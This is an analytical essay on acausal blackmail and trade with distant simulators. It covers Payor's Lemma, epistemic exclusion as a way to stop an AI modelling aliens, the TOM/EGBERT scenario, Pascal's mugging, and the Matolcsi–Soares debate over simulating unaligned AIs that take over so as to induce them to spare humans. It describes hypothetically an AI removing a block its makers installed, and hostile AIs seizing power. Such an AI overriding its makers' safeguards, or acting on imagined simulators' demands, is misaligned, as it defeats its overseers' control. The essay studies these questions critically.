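Habdank suggests experiments, but a search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of whether real AI systems act on beliefs about distant simulators. The nearest evidence is from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which reports that signals of similarity between agents can induce language models to cooperate.

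### Proofs instead of simulations

If two isolated parties try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on endlessly. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* argues that a universe's simulation of itself always runs more slowly than the universe, because the universe also contains stars, planets and other things that aren't part of the simulator. Its inhabitants can therefore never use the simulation to learn their next action before they take it. A commenter replied that prediction doesn't need a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of trustworthiness the officials will look for, and exploit them, without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts.

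The mathematician Andrew Critch makes a more exact version of this point. He argues that isolated parties can reason about each other more efficiently by writing proofs than by running simulations, and that proofs can avoid the endless regress. One of his tools is Payor's Lemma, a short theorem about provability. The twins in the hotel can illustrate it. Let x be the claim that both of them take short showers, and write □x for "x is provable". Each twin adopts the rule of taking a short shower if she can prove that □x → x, meaning that if x is provable, it is true. Then:

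1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because line 1 turns any proof of x into a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, because both twins follow the rule.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because the first four lines are a proof of line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Ann and Beth can each write these six lines in their own rooms without running a copy of the other. But the third line depends on both of them following the rule, and each needs to know that the other does. Ann can use a proof to work out what follows from what she knows about Beth, but not to find out what rule Beth has adopted.

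Critch's point therefore helps the simulator with only part of its plan. Two parties that already know each other's rules could reach an agreement, or perhaps understand a threat, without simulating anyone. But if the simulator only proves things about the target and never runs a copy of it, there are no hostages for the target to worry about and no chance that the target is itself one of the simulator's copies.

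Critch doesn't think the method leads to blackmail. He considers bargaining with one distant party at a time inefficient, and would rather ask which norms a wide range of civilisations could accept. The norms he suggests include asking for consent before entering someone's home, or before visiting an inhabited planet. He compares this inquiry to moral philosophy, and warns against focusing on a single imagined party that might treat people badly.

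### An AI that doesn't think about aliens

If the harm comes from the AI's own model of distant minds, its makers could try to stop it from modeling them. *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". No known task requires an AI to think about aliens, unless its makers want it to act on a grand scale on its own judgement. An AI too simple to model a dangerous mind or consider logical decision theories doesn't need the restriction.

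Christiano doubts that the restriction would work, because he thinks it is futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering these scenarios if people can imagine them. He also expects an AI with that much computing power to think about how to think, so its makers would have to ensure in any case that it judged its own weaknesses correctly. A reply on the same page describes an AI with great ability but deliberately limited goals. If this AI models a hostile mind without such limits, the modeled mind could be dangerous even though it is smaller than the AI that contains it.

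The general technique is epistemic exclusion, which Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* defines as making an AI not model some part of reality, or model it only in a restricted way. Ideally the AI would also not want to model it. According to the article, nobody had investigated how to do this in a way that would survive the AI's reflection on its own design. This is difficult because facts are connected. An AI mathematician that must never know whether 333 is prime can't use the rule that a number is divisible by nine if its digits add up to nine, at least when it sees 333. It also has to avoid noticing the result of multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1. An AI barred from modelling the contents of a basement might build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job, because this helps it predict the rest of the house. The article allows that an imperfect exclusion might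 be good enough in practice.

Lorec objects that even an AI with one limited task will be strongly drawn to think about distant superintelligences, partly because other subjects lead to them. For example, an AI that wonders why astronomers have seen no aliens will naturally ask what advanced civilisations do. Its makers can't control exactly where its thoughts go, because they will not have designed every important part of its mind by hand. Lorec also thinks that an AI which values humans has to check that its makers really are human. People can take this for granted about each other because they are the same kind of creature, but the AI can't. In the story about *True Names*, this need to check is why the AI feels obliged to remove the block.

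The AI needs to check because its goals depend on who is behind its experiences, which is also what made Yudkowsky's AI vulnerable. But an AI with such goals also has a reason to leave the block alone, because its makers installed it deliberately and, if they are who they seem to be, removing it would go against their wishes. Since the block is very weak evidence of alien interference, an AI that weighed the evidence properly would usually leave it in place.

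The AI in Lorec's story suspects that distant superintelligences planted the block, so it is already thinking about them, which the block was supposed to prevent. A complete block would stop the suspicion from forming, so the objection applies only to incomplete ones. The example of 333 gives reason to expect that most blocks will be incomplete. Lorec would prefer to make the AI able to think about distant superintelligences safely, by aligning what the post calls its "logical immune system", but admits to having no idea how to do this.

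## How could the target tell which simulator to obey?

A target that takes distant simulators seriously still has to choose which one to obey. A commenter on Lorec's *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* illustrated this difficulty with a story about an AI called TOM.

TOM runs on Earth. Somewhere else in the multiverse, a superintelligence called EGBERT, which has never had any contact with Earth, has made a trillion simulations of TOM for reasons of its own. TOM somehow comes to suspect this. Since the copies vastly outnumber the original, TOM concludes that it is almost certainly one of them and therefore at EGBERT's mercy. The commenter asked how TOM knows that EGBERT exists, how it would know what EGBERT wants, and why it should obey EGBERT rather than EGBERT-2, which also runs a trillion copies of TOM but wants something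 different.

The commenter had seen no coherent answers in the fourteen years since Roko's post. EGBERT can't send TOM any hints, and TOM's own model of EGBERT may be wrong. Even a perfect model of EGBERT wouldn't give TOM a reason to put EGBERT's wishes before EGBERT-2's.

The commenter did not object to reasoning about predictors in general. In Newcomb's problem, the participant only has to believe that the predictor is accurate, which may be reasonable for a program that knows the predictor has a copy of it. There is also only one predictor, and the participant knows the rules of the game, whereas TOM has to work out who the players are.

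### If every possible simulator exists

The commenter could think of only one basis for believing in EGBERT, the view that all possible worlds exist, or at least a great many of them. Modal realism, the strong form of this view, holds that they all exist, so EGBERT exists as long as its description contains no contradiction. The more modest many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that the universe keeps branching and that everything the laws of physics allow happens in some branch. A worried LessWrong user relied on this interpretation to argue that somewhere an alien with a powerful AI is certain to be attempting acausal blackmail, so nobody can dismiss the threat as unlikely.

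But if EGBERT exists because it is possible, then so do EGBERT-2 and simulators with every other possible wish. Similarly, a library of every possible letter would include one containing an order to build a machine and another containing an order not to, so learning that the library has the first letter would give the reader no reason to build the machine.

The weight of each kind of simulator, meaning how much of reality it makes up, might give TOM a reason to obey one over another. Another LessWrong user told the worried one that a tiny sliver of reality in which something random happens isn't very relevant. The worried user thought that an alien could make up for its rarity by running enough copies, and in principle it could. Suppose that for every world with an original TOM, there are f worlds with an EGBERT that runs a trillion copies of TOM. Then there are f × 10¹² copies for each original.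 If f is 10⁻⁹, there are 1,000 copies for each original. If f is 10⁻¹⁵, there is only one copy for every 1,000 originals, and TOM should be confident that it runs on Earth.

Nobody knows f. Quantum mechanics assigns weights to branches, which physicists use to predict the results of experiments, but no one can calculate the total weight of the branches that contain blackmailing aliens. Modal realism doesn't come with weights, and counting worlds doesn't help when there are infinitely many of each kind. One sceptic wanted someone to model the question by taking every program in some very simple language and counting how many would cooperate with distant partners. The sceptic suspected that these might be vastly outnumbered by programs that mistakenly "traded" with partners that didn't exist.

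The commenter hypothesized that rivals with contradictory aims will defeat any attempt to bargain at a distance, but didn't claim that TOM should ignore its copies. If the copies really do outnumber the originals, TOM is right to take that into account, and its makers can only try to give it evidence that they made it.

### Weighing opposite demands

Suppose EGBERT wants TOM to build a machine and will harm any copy that doesn't, while EGBERT-2 will harm any copy that does. Let p₁ be TOM's credence that it is in EGBERT's hands, and p₂ its credence that it is in EGBERT-2's. Let h be the harm that either of them would do, and c the cost of building the machine. If TOM refuses to build, it expects to lose p₁h. If it builds, it expects to lose p₂h + c. Obeying EGBERT therefore gains

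(p₁ − p₂)h − c.

If the two credences are equal, the first term is zero however large h is, so TOM should refuse and avoid losing c. But suppose p₁ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, p₂ is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ and c is 1, so that the credences differ by 10⁻¹⁰. If h is a million, obeying gains 0.0001 − 1, a net loss of 0.9999. If h is a trillion (10¹²), obeying gains 100 − 1, or 99. TOM should then build the machine, even though it thinks EGBERT-2 is almost as likely to punish it for building as EGBERT is for refusing.

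So a rival doesn't cancel a threat just by existing. When h is a trillion, refusing is better only if the two credences agree to within about one part in a thousand, and when h is 10³⁰, they must agree to within one part in 10²¹. If the simulators threaten different harms, TOM must compare p₁h₁ with p₂h₂, so a rival that is half as likely can still cancel EGBERT's threat by threatening twice the harm.

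TOM's ignorance of what simulators want therefore defeats the threat only if TOM's credences balance, and balance more exactly as the threatened harm grows, or if there is a limit to how much any harm can count. That limit must also be low enough, which with the credences above means less than 10¹⁰ times what TOM would lose by obeying.

### The many-gods objection

Philosophers had already used the possibility of rivals to object to a much older argument. In notes published in 1670, Blaise Pascal argued that even a doubter should bet on God, because the bettor gives up something finite and may win infinite happiness. The many-gods objection is that other gods are possible too, including one who rewards people for refusing Pascal's bet.

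When the prize is infinite, this objection holds even if the credences are unequal. A one-in-a-billion chance of infinite happiness and a one-in-a-trillion chance both have infinite expected value, so comparing them gives no reason to prefer the likelier god. The likelier god does have an advantage when the stakes are finite, and a difference of 10% was enough to make TOM build the machine.

One LessWrong reader denied that other gods neutralise the wager, comparing it to a game at a gaming table. If choosing 1 wins a lottery ticket and choosing 0 doesn't, the games at other tables have no bearing on which number to choose. That is true if the games are separate. EGBERT-2 matters because it rewards the opposite choice from EGBERT in the same decision. A third simulator that wants TOM to plant a garden and has no interest in machines is like a game at another table, because TOM could please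 both it and EGBERT.

But separate demands still weaken one another, because TOM has to divide its credence among them. Suppose TOM thinks there is one chance in a billion that some blackmailer controls it, and can think of 1,000 equally likely, compatible demands. Each then has a credence of 10⁻¹². If obeying a demand loses TOM one unit of utility, each is worth meeting only if the threatened harm is greater than 10¹² units. If TOM knew what the blackmailer would demand, the harm would only have to be greater than 10⁹. Above 10¹², TOM ought to meet as many of the thousand imagined demands as it can.

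The many-gods objection didn't comfort the worried user, because it seemed to mean that some simulator would punish you whatever you did. If one alien wants you to order chocolate ice cream and another wants vanilla, either choice would get you punished. Another reader replied that we can just as easily imagine simulators that reward people for ignoring threats, or that leave them alone. That reader treated the three kinds of god in Pascal's wager as interchangeable, which gave a two-in-three chance of a good or neutral outcome, but admitted that calling different kinds of alien equally likely would be an "illogical guess".

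The worried user may be right that some risk remains. But if p₁ and p₂ both equal p, TOM faces an expected loss of ph whether or not it builds the machine, so the risk gives it no reason to build. Another participant in the thread argued that the aliens can't coerce you into doing what they want if you don't know what that is.

### Pascal's mugging

LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* describes a "finite analogue of Pascal's wager", which Yudkowsky posed in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Each added arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, with 3^^^^3 far larger still. It seems that nobody could be sure enough the stranger was lying for refusal to be the better bet.

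*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. The mugger says he has magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, so Pascal expects to gain 100 days and give up one. He sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. His net expected gain of 99 is the same as TOM's was when h was a trillion.

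One possible defence is a firm policy of ignoring threats. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this would deal with the stranger from outside the Matrix but wouldn't help Pascal, because he faces an offer rather than a threat.

Pascal could protect himself by putting a ceiling on how good or bad anything can be. If no outcome were worth more than a million happy days, the mugger's best promise would be worth 10⁻¹⁰ of a day. One reader of Yudkowsky's post supported a ceiling by citing the philosopher Vann McGee's proof that someone who has no ceiling and thinks infinitely many states of the world are possible can be talked into a set of bets that is sure to lose. But under a ceiling, further suffering eventually hardly counts. When another reader remarked that killing some vastly greater number of puppies didn't feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3 of them, someone mocked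 the remark as insensitive to scale.

Alternatively, Pascal could become more sceptical as the promises grow. He begins to do this in Bostrom's dialogue, giving one chance in 1,000 to being paid 100 livres and a much lower chance to being paid 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger never objects. If Pascal's credence in a promise of x happy days is always below one in x million, no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. But *Pascal's Muggle* points out that someone sceptical enough to dismiss any claim, however large, would have to go on disbelieving a stranger's offer to save a googolplex of lives even after the stranger snapped their fingers and a giant silhouette appeared.

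In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue Bostrom's dialogue and show how the mugger might get around Pascal's scepticism. When Pascal adopts a rule like the one above, the mugger says that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently promising the same. The expected value then has no limit, even if Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story sounds crazy. Pascal can restore a limit by making his credence fall exponentially, but his only reason for choosing that rule is to keep his wallet.

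Hiller and Hasan's solution is a version of the many-gods objection. One of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he refused. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word, so the two possibilities cancel. The mugger's trick was to draw attention to only one of them. Hiller and Hasan still count small probabilities that don't cancel. A car trip has a tiny chance of making the climate worse and an even smaller chance of making it better, so a driver should take the risk into account.

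The obvious objection is that the mugger has at least said what he will do. One LessWrong reader observed that people keep their word more often than chance, and that even slight evidence matters when the stakes are this large. Hiller and Hasan answer that a being with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet, so his asking for one is evidence that he doesn't have them. That seems a good reason to distrust this mugger, but it depends on the details of his story.

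TOM's case is easier in this respect because EGBERT hasn't said anything. It hasn't named a harm or given TOM any assurance to weigh against the chance that EGBERT-2 exists. TOM itself has to think of a value for h, and it can imagine EGBERT-2 threatening just as much harm. Hiller and Hasan's mugger tries something similar when he tells the reader to imagine that he is secretly the next person they will meet, and to give that person their wallet in return for an unspoken offer. So the cancellation argument works better against acausal blackmail than against the mugger it was meant for.

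The credences may not balance. Yudkowsky didn't think that symmetry solved his problem, and a participant in the 2007 discussion doubted that an AI would find the two probabilities exactly equal if it calculated them without wanting them to cancel. Under Solomonoff induction, for example, if the shortest program for EGBERT-2's world were one bit longer than the shortest program for EGBERT's, EGBERT would be twice as probable. Hiller and Hasan allow that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but say that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to favour either set.

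If you know that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side, your credence in heads should be exactly one half. TOM's credences could balance in the same way even if EGBERTs are in fact more common than EGBERT-2s. But a little evidence would upset this balance. If you see the coin land heads once, your credence that it will land heads next time should rise to 52%. If h is large enough, an equally small clue about what simulators want would make TOM obey.

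### Can the target guess what simulators want?

People who take acausal extortion seriously have tried to supply such a clue in LessWrong threads. One user argued that Roko's version of the threat, in which an AI punishes those who didn't help to create it, is a natural focal point. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station. Far more people have heard of Roko's AI than of one that punishes those who did help to create it, so the user thought Roko's was more likely to be the one making threats.

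A sceptic replied that an AI's fame among people who know almost nothing about it has very little effect on which AI will exist. The user agreed, but thought fame might still affect how an AI chose to behave once it existed. The sceptic also doubted that anyone has any idea what superintelligences would treat as a focal point.

Unlike the friends in the city, who don't mind where they meet, a simulator cares what the target does. If it wants gardens and the best-known demand is for machines, it gains nothing by punishing people who fail to build machines. The simulator also has to know which demand is best known. A future AI on Earth could find out by reading the old threads, but EGBERT has no access to them.

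The same user made a stronger argument about what any AI would want, famous or not. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. Similarly, even if we couldn't predict a superintelligence's plans, we could still expect it to want to exist. Another user thought that aliens with different ultimate goals would share many intermediate ones, so their demands wouldn't be random.

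The sceptic answered that people have a good theory of chess and long experience with it, but have neither for superintelligences or acausal bargaining. The user objected that the rules of chess are enough, without experience of superhuman play. That seems right, but the rules specify what counts as winning. We can work out that Stockfish values its queen because we know it is trying to give checkmate, but TOM doesn't know what EGBERT is trying to do.

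Nearly all powerful minds may share some wishes, such as the wish for more resources, but minds with the same wish can make opposite demands. Both players in a chess game want to keep their queens, so knowing this doesn't help a bystander who has to remove one queen decide which to take. Similarly, if several AIs could come to exist and each wants to be the one that does, helping one harms the others. The sceptic imagined two possible AIs that hate each other, one of which would torture anyone who had helped the other.

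The user thought the threat would survive this, for two reasons. One was that a simple blackmailer is more likely than one whose purpose is to punish people for obeying the simple one. An AI that wants to cover the universe with watery planets is likewise more likely than one with the opposite aim. This is plausible, but a rival needn't have the opposite aim. An AI that wants to make paperclips would need the same matter as the AI that wants planets, so it has a reason to discourage people from helping that AI. A simulator that just wanted Earth left as it is would also oppose the machine, and its goal is at least as simple as EGBERT's.

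The user's other reason was that AIs indifferent to humans might form an alliance, since all of them would willingly make humans suffer for a better chance of existing. The sceptic saw no reason to expect this, because these AIs would probably differ from one another as much as from AIs that care about people. AIs that care about people might be the largest single group, because attempts to build one all aim at roughly the same values, while the failures would have a huge range of other values. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) also predicts that any real dealings with distant superintelligences would involve many of them at once. It compares humans to "a child in a room full of adults, some friendly, others not".

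The user admitted they couldn't predict anything confidently, but wouldn't ignore even a 1% chance of torture. The sceptic thought the user's own brain was acting like Pascal's mugger, and recommended falling back on common sense when an abstract argument is frightening and hard to assess. The user rejected the comparison, arguing that many people expect a superintelligent AI to exist one day, while nobody expects to meet a wizard from outside the Matrix.

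This distinction is fair, although it applies to Roko's future AI and not to EGBERT. But a good reason to expect some superintelligent AI is also a reason to expect its rivals. If p₁ and p₂ were equal and both become a thousand times larger, they remain equal, and obeying still gains nothing. If p₁ was 10% larger than p₂, the difference also becomes a thousand times larger, so a harm of ten million is enough to justify building the machine, instead of the ten billion needed before.

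## How could a simulator know whom to duplicate?

The story about TOM doesn't explain how EGBERT could simulate an AI on a planet it had no contact with. Unlike a kidnapper, who can choose a child by watching the house, EGBERT can't observe anything on Earth. It could try to derive a description of TOM by working out what the laws of physics would produce. Otherwise it has to simulate a selection of the agents it thinks likely to exist, and TOM might not be among them.

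### Simulators with records and simulators without

Identifying and copying a target is easiest for a simulator that shares the target's past. Roko's AI would come into existence on Earth, where it could read its targets' old posts, emails and medical records. These records would have gaps, because people don't write down most of what they see and think, but the AI would at least know whom it was trying to copy. A simulator in another universe has no such records. It doesn't know that Earth exists, or which laws of physics hold in our universe.

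Some simulators would have only partial records of the agents they might duplicate. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, two branches of the universe share a history until they split, and neither can affect the other afterwards. A simulator in one branch therefore has records of the other branch up to the split but none from later.

Proposals to protect people from a hostile AI rely on simulators of this kind. People promise that if they build an AI that shares their values, they will later simulate the hostile AIs they might have built instead, and treat each one according to how it treats the people in its simulation. A hostile AI that takes over in a branch where they failed then has to consider that it may be in one of these simulations. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it on the SL4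 message board in 2007.

In Matolcsi's own version, the simulators make offers instead of threats. They run many societies that are about to build a powerful AI. If the AI takes over but leaves the people free on Earth for at least a billion years, it gets ten planets in the simulators' universe. If it doesn't, it can expect at most a server to run on. By leaving the people free, an AI that wants paperclips gives up one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in a simulation. It has to commit to sparing them before it is clever enough to find out which it is in.

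Because the branches share a history, people can also send the AI a message by publishing the promise before the branches split. Matolcsi says he wrote mainly to give a future AI this evidence. The message comes from the simulators' ancestors, though, not from the simulators themselves.

Wei Dai doubted that people today could bind their successors. He compared them to a child who vows to spend all the money they ever earn on comic books, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult would usually honour a solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on action figures, which is closer to what he is asking for. Another commenter, avturchin, expected a young AI to think the promise had a 50% chance of being kept and to accept the deal anyway.

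But the records don't include the hostile AI's code, because nobody has built that AI in the branches where people succeed. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whose earlier arguments Matolcsi was answering, remarked in the comments that people who have exactly the right code have waited too long and are about to die. People in branches that split from ours just before a disaster know the most about it, but nearly all of them die in it too. Those in branches that split earlier are more likely to survive, but they know less about us and have more lost civilisations to care about.

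Soares illustrated this with a branch that would have survived only if 75 50-50 chance events had gone differently. For each survivor there are 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², branches that die. Even if the survivors gave away all the matter in their universe, they couldn't give each dead branch one star. Matolcsi saw no reason to count from the present instead of from 200 years ago. Soares agreed that if the split had come 50 years ago, 75 chance events would very likely be enough. But over 50 years, chance events would also have caused different people to be born in the two branches, so the AI might well have had different makers.

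### What missing information costs

Each missing bit of information doubles the number of candidates a simulator has to consider. If it lacks 20 bits, it has 2²⁰, or about a million, candidates. If it has no reason to prefer any of them, it can spend only about a millionth of its budget on each. EGBERT's budget was a trillion simulations, which it would have to divide like this:

| Missing bits | Candidates | Simulations of each candidate |
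| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 billion |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1 |
| 75 | about 4 × 10²² | 1 chance in about 40 billion of having any |

Soares argued against Matolcsi that the resources distant parties can devote to one particular civilisation fall exponentially with the number of bits they lack about it. He guessed that even a civilisation that put a star's worth of resources into the problem would be left at least 50 bits short, and thought it could easily be 1,000. Suppose it is 50, and that only one related branch in a billion survives, which adds about 30 bits. The total of 80 is more than 75, so the survivors couldn't spare a star for us.

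He explained why so many bits might be missing by comparing history to a gas that was squeezed into the corner of a box and released long ago. It is easy to invent an arrangement of molecules that looks like gas filling a box, but much harder to invent one that would gather in the corner again if time ran backwards, as the real one must. Similarly, a simulator can easily invent a plausible human civilisation, but the vast majority of plausible civilisations may never have arisen anywhere. To do much better, it might have to simulate a good part of the universe from the big bang onwards.

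In reply, avturchin pointed out that a wrong model of us is a correct model of somebody else. Suppose a million different AIs really exist, and a million simulators each run one copy of every one of them. Each AI then has a million copies, even though no simulator knew anything about any particular AI. Suppose instead that only one of those AIs exists, and a single simulator runs the same million simulations. The real AI then has one copy, and the other 999,999 simulations match no real AI.

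On average, a simulator wastes nothing by not knowing which real agent it is copying, as long as it copies real agents in the right proportions. The waste comes from simulating agents that don't exist anywhere. Soares's missing bits measure how much more widely the simulators' guesses are spread than the real agents, so avturchin's reply succeeds only if the guesses are about as concentrated as the real agents.

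### Does the simulator have to copy anyone in particular?

Matolcsi thought that the simulators didn't need to copy the real AI. He imagined a universe with only two AIs, one in the real world and one in a simulation run by aliens. One wants paperclips, the other wants corkscrews, and their worlds differ in many ways. God tells both of them that they are the only two AIs and that one of them is in a simulation. An AI that gives up a planet receives ten real ones if it is the simulated AI, but nothing if it is the real one.

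If a simulated planet is worth nothing, an AI that thinks it has an even chance of being in the simulation expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1, or 4.5 planets, by giving one up. Matolcsi expected both AIs to give up a planet. The aliens would then have obtained a planet from an AI they had never copied and knew nothing about.

Simulators can also find out what an AI wants by watching it in their simulation before they reward it. This answers one of Soares's earlier objections, that survivors wouldn't know whether to offer another branch's AI paperclips or giant gold obelisks. The real AI only has to believe that if it were in a simulation, the simulators would find out what it wanted.

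Soares replied that the argument depends on God's announcement. Without it, each AI has to work out how likely it is to be in a simulation. Its world looks like the product of simple laws and an orderly history. If the simulators choose from 2ᴺ equally likely worlds, each simulation has a one in 2ᴺ chance of matching the AI's world. The AI should therefore be confident that it is real, unless the simulators can run something like 2ᴺ simulations.

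Matolcsi answered that the AI is as ignorant as the simulators. Suppose half of all civilisations build a safe AI, and each of these later runs two simulations in which a hostile AI takes over. There are then two simulated hostile AIs for every real one, so a young hostile AI should give itself a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, that its makers have two eyes, and its chief maker's name. Some of these facts may be very rare in the real world, but the AI doesn't know which ones. The facts are equally surprising whether it is real or simulated, so its credence should stay at two-thirds.

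The two men disagree about how much the target knows about which agents are real. Suppose there is one AI on Earth, and EGBERT runs one copy of each of a million candidates for that AI. If TOM somehow knows that the AI on Earth fits TOM's own description exactly, TOM could be either that AI or the matching copy, and counting them equally gives even odds. If TOM has no idea which candidate is on Earth, the AI there has only a one in a million chance of fitting TOM's description, while one of EGBERT's copies is certain to fit it, so the odds that TOM is a copy are a million to one.

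So EGBERT's poor aim protects TOM only if TOM knows enough about real agents to recognise that most of EGBERT's simulations are misses. This is an uncomfortable result for anyone who hoped that the simulator's ignorance would defeat the threat, because an ignorant target can't take advantage of it. (The calculation also assumes that TOM is sure EGBERT exists and should count every being in its position equally.)

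Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that a panel of judges would side with him. While the two were privately working out the terms, Soares conceded. He accepted that the simulators' guesses needn't be spread more widely than reality. They could, for example, wait for life to evolve naturally in their part of the universe, watch until it was about to launch a hostile AI, and use that AI as their sample. He also accepted that even if their guesses were spread too widely, AIs that couldn't tell simulations from reality should still take the deal.

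Another commenter, dxu, still thought that Soares's original view was right. dxu argued that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, so if no simulator had run its exact surroundings, it would correctly conclude that it was real. But dxu admitted that this argument depends heavily on the reasoner being ideal, and that it was unclear how it would apply to a limited one. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool in practice, and that simulators could get much less from an AI they couldn't fool.

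This dispute was about offers. Matolcsi insisted that he never wanted to threaten an AI, and that every AI he simulated should end up glad to exist. But a blackmailer would also need to know whom to simulate, and could solve the problem in the same way. It could simulate a wide range of young AIs and harm the ones that refused its demand, without a description of TOM or any other real AI. TOM would still have to work out what the demand was. Matolcsi's AI has an easier task because it knows people and can expect their descendants to want people spared.

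### How exact must a duplicate be?

A duplicate has to match only what the original experiences and remembers, and agents know only part of what is true of them. If Ann doesn't remember the colour of her grandmother's curtains, a simulator that copies her can get it wrong without contradicting her memory. If the copy telephones her mother to ask, the simulator can make up any answer that fits what Ann already remembers.

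The simulator has to match only the facts that its target is aware of. Suppose 100 yes-or-no facts would distinguish TOM from every other AI that might exist, but TOM is aware of only 40 of them. EGBERT can ignore the other 60. If EGBERT can work out 20 of the 40 from its knowledge of physics and engineering, it lacks 20 bits and has about a million candidates. If TOM were aware of all 100 facts and EGBERT could still work out only 20, it would lack 80 bits, and a trillion simulations would almost certainly not include a match.

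A target can therefore make itself harder to copy by learning more about itself before it chooses. This only helps if the simulator can't make up the new facts. If TOM reads a file about its own training, a million copies of TOM could each read a different invented file and find it convincing. Reading the file protects TOM only if TOM can tell that it is the sort of file a real history would produce. Matolcsi expected computer simulations to be good enough to fool a young AI that ran such tests. He wrote that, in the worst case, the simulators could set aside real planets, surround them with fake stars, and let life evolve there until it built an AI.

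Facts that TOM doesn't know about itself may still affect what it does. Two AIs with the same memories but different code could feel exactly alike and make opposite choices. This doesn't matter if TOM complies only because it can't tell whether it is the original or a copy. But TOM might instead feel sure that it is the original and comply because it cares about hostages who will do whatever it does. A rough copy might refuse when TOM complies, and then TOM's compliance wouldn't save the copy. To threaten a target of this kind, the simulator has to match the parts of TOM that produce the decision, including any that TOM has never examined.

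### Sampling and free-riding

Simulators might improve their samples by pooling what they learn. Davidson (2026), in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, argues that a simulation of our world, whatever its purpose, would show who ends up with power after advanced AI arrives, what they value, and whether they want to trade with distant civilisations. Even someone who ran it for entertainment could sell this information to neighbours who wanted to make such trades. These buyers and sellers would live in the same universe but run different simulations.

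This would save the neighbours some work, but one commenter found the argument weak because people produce information that would be useful to others far more often than they sell it. A simulation could also show the neighbours only how a certain kind of civilisation would behave if it existed, not whether it exists. Similarly, Ivo couldn't learn from talking to Mara's stand-in that it was snowing in her universe.

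Another commenter objected that there are too many civilisations in the multiverse for anyone to simulate them all. A civilisation can only simulate a sample and use the statistics to decide how to trade. This gives every civilisation a reason to free-ride. Suppose each one simulates 1,000 others, finds that 900 of them are generous to distant strangers, and responds by being generous to everyone. A civilisation that secretly keeps its resources for itself still benefits from this generosity, because its choice hardly changes anyone's statistics. If enough civilisations reason like this, the trade may break down.

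The reply was that more civilisations also means more simulators. If each civilisation simulates a million others, each should be simulated about a million times. A civilisation could then reward only those it has simulated, and only if it sees them rewarding those they simulate. Free-riders would lose those rewards, so the arrangement could be stable once it existed, though the reply did not establish whether civilisations could ever reach it. Another suggestion in the reply was that when the civilisations in your simulation run their own simulations, you could make your own universe one of the universes they simulate, which would guarantee that the trade went both ways.

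The arithmetic is right as an average, but it assumes that all simulators sample real civilisations, and the sampling might be very uneven. *Our Reality* imagines that our world is a simulation run by an AI that wants paperclips and is estimating which other superintelligences it will meet. The AI gives more weight to advanced civilisations that arose early in the universe, so it simulates more of them. If simulators in general devoted half of their simulations to a favoured 1% of civilisations, each of those would have about 50 million simulations of itself, and each of the others about 500,000. Simulators might also leave out some kinds of civilisation altogether.

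A blackmailer doesn't need the cooperative arrangement in the reply, because it isn't exchanging anything. It can harm each simulated agent for that agent's own refusal, whether or not other simulators do the same. But blackmailers could also free-ride. If several want the same thing and targets already fear simulators in general, each blackmailer would benefit from that fear without running any duplicates.

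## Should someone who knows of a duplicate doubt which one they are?

A free-riding blackmailer needs targets that already suspect they are duplicates. It is hard to judge whether they should when they must also guess who the simulator is, what it wants and whom it has copied. Elga invented a case in which the target knows all this and only has to work out whether he is the original or a duplicate.

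Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth. He receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, or PDF, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The PDF has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its "skepticism lab". Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both men are now reading the letter. If Dup shuts down his battlestation and surrenders within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. (The letter reaches both readers by ordinary causal means, which a distant simulator doesn't have.)

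The reader might think, "Both men are in exactly the state I'm in, so I could be Dup, and my plans aren't worth the risk of torture." Or, having resolved in advance to ignore news of this kind, he might stay certain that he was Dr. Evil. Any duplicate would be equally certain but, by bad luck, wrong. Elga argues that the reader should take the possibility that he is Dup very seriously, and should surrender.

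### Can Dr. Evil trust his memories?

Both men seem to remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, so the memory can't show the reader which of them he is.

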